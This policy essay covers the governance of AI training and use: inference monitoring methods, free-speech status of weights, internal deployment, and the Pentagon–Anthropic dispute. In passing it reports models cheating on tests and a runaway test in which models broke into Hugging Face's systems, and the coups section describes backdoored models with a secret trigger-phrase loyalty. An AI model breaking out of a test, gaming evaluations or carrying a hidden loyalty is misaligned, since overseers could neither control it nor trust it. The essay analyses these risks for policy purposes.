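Many people pay a cloud company to run an open model instead of downloading it, because they don't own suitable chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and argues that firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. These firms can see requests and close accounts, much as a developer can when it hosts its own model.

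In a September 2026 study, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined twenty ways such companies could govern inference. He sorted them into three categories and rated how ready each one was, mainly from the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Category | Purpose | Ready now | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | To record what a service is doing | Four of six, including token counts and customer identity | Logs of which parts of a model a request activates; energy use per request |
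| Verification | To check that the records are true | Four of seven, including signed records of an AI agent's actions | Secure hardware that certifies which model is running; mathematical proof of how a model produced an answer; certificates for each answer |
| Enforcement | To limit what a model or customer can do | All seven, including filters, usage limits and an off-switch | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are therefore ready, two need some further engineering, two need several years of research, and one is speculative. "Ready" means only that a major company already offers the underlying product, which doesn't guarantee that a regulator could rely on it. For example, reports on a model's abilities count as ready, although companies write them about their own models and nobody else has to confirm them. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person checked seven, agreed on five,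 and differed by one step on the other two.

Ansari then asked which users each method would stop. Against a user with few resources, thirteen of the twenty methods were adequate. The number fell to six against a moderately capable user and to three against one with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model on its own computers, none was adequate and seventeen were useless, because almost all of the methods need an honest company between the model and the user.

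These results fit the calculation about sixteen chips. Companies can control what most people do with hosted models, but the same tools don't work on anyone who can get the weights and a modest amount of hardware. This partial control may be acceptable for fraud or harassment, where stopping most offenders does a lot of good, but it is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where a single success could be a catastrophe.

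Monitoring inference also creates a privacy problem that monitoring training mostly avoids. A regulator of training might examine a few hundred large runs a year and read the developers' code, while a regulator of inference would deal with private conversations, including ones about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble. Sixteen chips alone can produce two million answers a day. Ansari says that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to monitoring communications than to inspecting a company's accounts, and that it is unclear how much monitoring privacy laws such as Europe's would allow.

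Jurisdiction is also unclear. A person in Kenya may send a question to an American company that answers it from a data centre in Ireland on chips made in Taiwan, and each country could claim some authority over the exchange. Yet many countries have no large training runs to regulate, so their only real influence over AI may be through rules on the services their citizens use, which is the kind of regulation Koonin prefers.

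### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a rule that officials could enforce might still be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they publish. A law requiring a licence to publish model weights would do this if weights count as speech.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission under export rules, and he sued. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges settled the matter.

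Programmers write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted and that nobody can read for meaning. This seems a good reason to treat the two differently, though one essay on Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If so, a restriction on them would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and to restrict no more than necessary.

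Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that a chatbot's answer is hard to understand as one person's message to another. If a chatbot names Paul as the best Beatle, neither the user nor anybody at OpenAI need agree. The article accepts that some laws on AI systems could violate the First Amendment. A rule against models that criticise the president is an obvious example, whatever courts decide about model weights in general.

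Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that the First Amendment status of weights is unclear but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove there that the film was unprotected. The court then had to rule promptly. Applied to weights, those rules would let developers challenge a refusal before their model was out of date, but they would leave officials little time to test the model.

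The free-speech objection is strongest against a licence to publish. A licence to train mainly restricts what a company does with its chips, and a company without one can still say what it likes about AI. MIRI's plan would also ban publishing and teaching some research. A research paper is plainly speech, so this ban is the part of the plan that American courts would be most likely to strike down, even though the plan needs it to keep the ceiling on training effective over time.

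### What evidence would settle the dispute

For training, governments could run a trial in which one team hides a run of about 10^24 FLOP among the ordinary work of several data centres, and another team, with the powers in MIRI's draft, tries to find it. If the inspectors caught nearly every run without raising many false alarms, Koonin's claim would be wrong for countries that let inspectors in. If they failed even with access to the data centres, a treaty would be unlikely to work. A second trial could hide 320 chips somewhere in a large country and ask foreign intelligence services to locate them. If they succeeded, that would answer Koonin's better argument, which is about states that refuse inspection.

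Both results would become outdated as algorithms improved. Researchers would have to keep measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of ability, including for models that others had distilled and models that think for longer. If that amount fell threefold a year, there would be some time to adjust a treaty's limits, but if it fell sixtyfold, the first trial's result would be nearly useless within a year.

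The most useful figure for judging control of release is the delay between a company withholding a model and somebody else publishing one that is as good at the dangerous task. Two years would give hospitals and banks time to repair their software, but two weeks would hardly justify restricting legitimate users. Investigators could also record whether attackers used a hosted model or a private copy. If nearly all of them used hosted models, better filters and identity checks would do more good than a ban on open weights.

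For control of use, independent testers would have to attack the hosted services and publish how often they succeeded, because product documentation can't show that. Engineers would also have to make verification work at the scale of a leading model, so that secure hardware could confirm to a regulator that a company had run the approved model with the required filters, without revealing what users had asked it.

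## Why control of development and control of use are run together

People confuse control of development with control of use partly because the two are linked in practice. Inspecting a training run and screening a customer's requests are different jobs, but a company that trains a model usually gets a good deal of control over its use as well. This link is strongest just after training, when only the developer has the model.

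### The developer as first user

When training ends, the developer holds the only copy of the weights and still has the chips. Take the imagined 70-billion-parameter model, which 2,048 H100s could train in three months. Sixteen such chips could produce about 11,400 tokens a second, so 2,048 could produce 128 times as many:

11,400 × 128 ≈ 1.46 million tokens a second

If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the company can run about 29,000 copies at once before anyone outside the company has seen the model. It can have them write software, look for security flaws or help design its next model.

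*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will always use their most advanced systems internally first, and finds hardly any rules for this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public should care about internal use even if every released model is safe, because it is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". A company that speeds up its research with its best model is also deciding what everybody else will get, and when. If a released product goes wrong, customers notice and the company often fixes it, but internal use has no customers to notice problems. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's runaway test in July only because the models had broken into its own systems.

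The law is unclear on this kind of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the line between "research", which is exempt, and "deployment", which is regulated, is so blurred that a company could use a model for everyday work without any regulatory obligations. A developer with 29,000 copies of a model writing its code could plausibly call that research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives more reason for hope. In most of the definitions it examined, "deploy" could mean more than releasing a model to the public, and some explicitly included internal use.

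A licence to train a model covers the company's internal use of that model only if someone writes this into the licence. If the licence's conditions end when training ends, the company with the most copies of the model is free to use them as it likes.

### How training could decide whom a model obeys

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note on a single Western project, takes this worry much further. In a podcast interview excerpted in *News You Can Use* (2025), he said a tiny group, possibly one person, could gain extreme "control over how the technology is built and how it's used".

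*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, cyberattacks and designing weapons. At present, anyone who wants to seize a country needs a lot of help, and even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI that was loyal only to the person at the top could replace them. Someone could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while other people used it. Or a few insiders could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves and build up their power until nobody could stop them.

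A secret loyalty is the clearest case of control over development turning into control over use. Suppose an engineer at an AI company trains a model to serve the chief executive whenever it encounters a certain phrase. The company sells the model to an army, which writes strict rules about who may use it and for what. Even if every soldier followed those rules, the chief executive could still command the model. Publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since each copy would have the same loyalty and nobody can yet read weights well enough to be sure of finding it.

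All this assumes that AI is capable enough to decide a struggle for power and that developers can reliably make it loyal. Developers currently have trouble stopping their models from cheating on tests. But a developer that could make a model dependably honest could probably also make it dependably loyal to one person, so progress against misalignment might make this danger worse.

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. A general could use a model that somebody else had trained, so the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose cover both development and use. Developers would audit models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several other parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from several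 independent suppliers.

Davidson and colleagues also separate concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. Ten companies might train equally good models, yet a single executive at one of them could use its model without anybody checking. A licensing law that kept all ten companies in business would not restrict how that executive used the model.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

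In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how far a developer can control what a customer does with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for purposes including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a person making the decision.

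In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that its suppliers should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

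On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep suspect products out of its systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

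Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

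Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

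Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two bans only if officials called the company for permission in real time. If his account is accurate, the offer is the best evidence for the Pentagon's side, because a commander can't sensibly wait for a supplier's permission.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Congress requires companies to challenge designations under one of them in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled almost entirely for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

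| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate it, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
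| Anthropic's power over Claude | None over a model already in the Pentagon's systems | It shapes each new version through training |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. It held that the definition in its own statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Their conflict is over the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had no emergency that excused skipping a hearing, but the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims.

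Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk a designation too. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that a law meant to protect against foreign espionage could now be used to coerce suppliers.

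On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

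### How much control Anthropic had

Anthropic's two bans existed only in a contract. It supplied models to the Pentagon and its contractors, who ran them on systems Anthropic could not access. Anthropic could not see the military's requests, change a model after delivery or shut it down. If the Pentagon had secretly used Claude for surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. In June, by contrast, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 on the day it received the export order, because it controlled that service.

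Training gave Anthropic more lasting power. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and so would need new versions, whose behaviour Anthropic would decide. This is a sound account of how control of development carries over into use, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because every developer shapes its models through training. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before approving it. Those tests should catch a model that refuses orders, though they might miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

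Competition limited this power. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Even if Anthropic kept its own model out of autonomous weapons, it couldn't stop the military from using another company's. Refusing was also expensive enough that a smaller company might well have signed. Anthropic estimated that if the courts let all the government's measures take effect, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and it would lose billions of dollars in 2026.

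Anthropic's refusal would have mattered much more if Anthropic had been the only company allowed to train such models. The Pentagon would then have had to accept the two bans or compel the company to drop them. It would also have had a far stronger reason to compel the company, and using the Defense Production Act to do so was already under consideration. A monopoly on development increases a company's power over use only as long as the government doesn't override that power.

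### One word for several acts

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "control" for different things. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position and objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is control by contract, which Anthropic did want. Michael's memorandum warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which suggests that the company could operate the model from outside. Anthropic's insistence on a contract term doesn't show that it could interfere with a working model, and by August the government had largely dropped the claim that it could.

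"Access" causes similar trouble because it has been used for three different things, and a company could agree to any one of them and refuse the other two. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The Pentagon already had the models, so it was demanding the freedom to choose what to use them for. When officials cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June, they were deciding who could use it. Under that month's executive order, access means that the government gets a model early to test it.

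Koonin makes this complaint about the phrase "regulate AI", and the D.C. Circuit's opinion contains an example when it mentions Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". That support was consistent with the company's stubborn resistance to the government, because Anthropic wanted rules for developers, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of a finished model.

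Laws add to the confusion when they cover several stages at once. The 2010 procurement law covers sabotage of a system's "design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, or maintenance". This breadth is sensible because a spy can plant a fault at any of those points, but it means that a single designation can rest on how a company builds a product or on how it might interfere with the product later. The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating both uses and large models in one statute. Support for banning social scoring and support for making developers report large training runs are separate opinions, but both count as support for "the AI Act".

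### Different dangers need different controls

People also misunderstand each other because they fear different things. A Brookings article from September 2026 is titled *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* "The AI existential threat" could mean a terrorist who makes a virus with a chatbot's help, a model that escapes human control, or a small group that takes power and never gives it back. Each would need different regulatory action.

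| Danger | Example | Controls that bear on it most directly | What those controls can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Rules on release, access and purposes | Private copies of open weights |
| Loss of control over AI | A model breaks out during an internal test | Limits on training, and monitoring of training and internal use | Dangerous models that already exist |
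| Concentration of power | A few insiders keep the strongest model for themselves | Checks on internal use, audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers, shared access | Governments that misuse models they have bought |

These are matters of emphasis, and most of the controls address more than one danger. A ceiling on training also denies criminals stronger models, and an account check can stop a would-be dictator who gets access to a model as a customer. But a rule aimed at one danger does not necessarily reduce another. For example, checks on customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

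A control meant to reduce one danger can make another worse. A government that feared losing control of AI might allow only one closely watched project to train large models, which would concentrate power in the way Hadshar and Davidson fear. Publishing the project's weights would make power less concentrated but misuse easier.

Sharing the best systems with several parties, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, is a compromise. The legislature, the courts, universities and rival companies could have the strongest model without everyone having it. This would help them notice and resist abuse, and a criminal would still have to pass a check to get access. It only works if the people who get access are independent of the people they are supposed to watch. They would not be independent if one office approved every member of the group, because that office could also remove them.

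Ownership bears mainly on the third danger, and only if the shares carry votes that can limit what executives do with an unreleased model.

### Thierer's common premise

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes nearly every proposal for stronger control and puts many of them in one category. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which the institute published in June 2026, he lists "global development bans", nationalisation, Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of each large AI company, and talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about the government taking shares or part of the profits.

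Thierer groups outright government ownership ("hard" nationalisation) with equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships ("soft" nationalisation) because he thinks both rest on a "dangerous common premise", that something as important as AI can't be entrusted to competing companies and their many separate experiments. In his view, markets reveal which ideas work by letting companies try many of them and fail. Once the government is a co-owner, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical methods to develop. He would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

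Thierer is right that the proposals share a distrust of leaving AI to the market, and politicians sometimes combine them. Sanders, for example, wants public shares partly so that the public can slow AI down. But the proposals have different effects. A fund that holds shares without votes doesn't choose technical methods. A ban on training above a set limit doesn't pick a winner among companies either, and under MIRI's draft they would all remain private. Thierer's argument about officials picking winners applies best to full nationalisation and to shares with votes. He needs a different argument against a ban, and the obvious one is that it would prevent discoveries of every kind above the limit.

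His alternative, a broad tax, can also pay people a share of AI profits, so he objects to the political power he expects to come with shares, not to sharing the money. That objection is reasonable for Sanders's bill, which would give the public half the votes on each board. For a partnership that only pays the Treasury a fixed percentage, it depends on whether officials would later use their position to influence the company. They might, since a government with money in a company has a reason to protect it from competitors, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

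Some supporters of control also confuse control of development with control of use. Someone who thinks AI is too important to leave to companies may assume that any transfer of authority to the government will help. But if the worry is a coup by a head of state, giving the government exclusive use of the best models would be about the worst response.

### "Few may train, so few may use"

Inferring that a model will have few users because it has few trainers assumes that the trainers will keep it to themselves or share it with hardly anyone. That assumption is usually false today. A handful of companies train the leading models and sell access to as many people as they can, because that is how they pay for the training. A single international project could do the same if its rules required it to license its models widely.

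The premise becomes true when a developer gains more from keeping a model than from selling it. A state laboratory that builds a cyber weapon has no reason to look for customers. A company might also stop selling its best model if it could make more money by using the model in-house to trade shares or design products. The premise is also true of every new model for a while. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would give its Mythos model only to selected partners, and the public first got Fable 5 nine weeks later. If models keep improving quickly, even that gap could give insiders a considerable advantage.

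A better version of the inference is that if few may train, few will decide what everyone else may do with the models. Even this depends on how many trainers there are and whether they act together. Suppose a customer wants a contract term that each developer has an even chance of refusing. With one developer, the customer fails half the time. With five that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is:

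0.5^5 ≈ 3%

Other companies were willing to do what Anthropic refused, so its refusal did not constrain the Pentagon. But if developers copied each other's policies, or a regulator made the same restriction a condition of every licence, the Pentagon would be no more likely to find a willing company among five licensed ones than if there were only one.

A customer who fears being cut off should want several independent developers, and so should a citizen who fears one company's private rules. A citizen who fears what the customer will do with AI should want fewer. If every developer had refused to help with mass surveillance, Americans would have had some protection that did not depend on Congress. When suppliers compete, a customer refused by one can turn to another, so Americans need a law to protect them.

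### "Everyone may use, so power is spread"

Wide access spreads power only if people outside the developer get roughly what the developer has. They need a model of similar strength, enough computing power to use it, and terms that nobody can suddenly withdraw. Access can be wide without any of these.

If the company offered the imagined model to everybody on the day it finished training, a subscriber could run one copy while the company could run 29,000. If the company also published the weights, a small firm with sixteen chips would still have less than 1% of the company's capacity. The subscriber and the firm would both be better off, but the company could test thousands of software systems for weaknesses in the time it took either of them to test a few. The inequality would be greater if the company also had a stronger, unreleased model.

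The company or a government can also end hosted access, as Fable 5's users found in June. Access to open weights is much harder to take away, but whoever trains the next model still decides whether to publish it. Seger and colleagues separate wider use from democratic governance, pointing out that letting the public use a model does not give them any say over it.

The inference holds best when several developers publish models close to the best that exist and many people can afford to run them. Then a company that raised its prices or imposed strange rules would lose its customers, and a group planning to seize power would face opponents with similar tools. The inference also holds better for some kinds of power than for others. A free chatbot can help a tenant answer a landlord's lawyer even if the landlord has the same chatbot, because the tenant previously had no lawyer. But a contest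 between hackers and the defenders of a power grid depends on who has the stronger model and more chips, so giving everyone a subscription does little to make the sides more equal.
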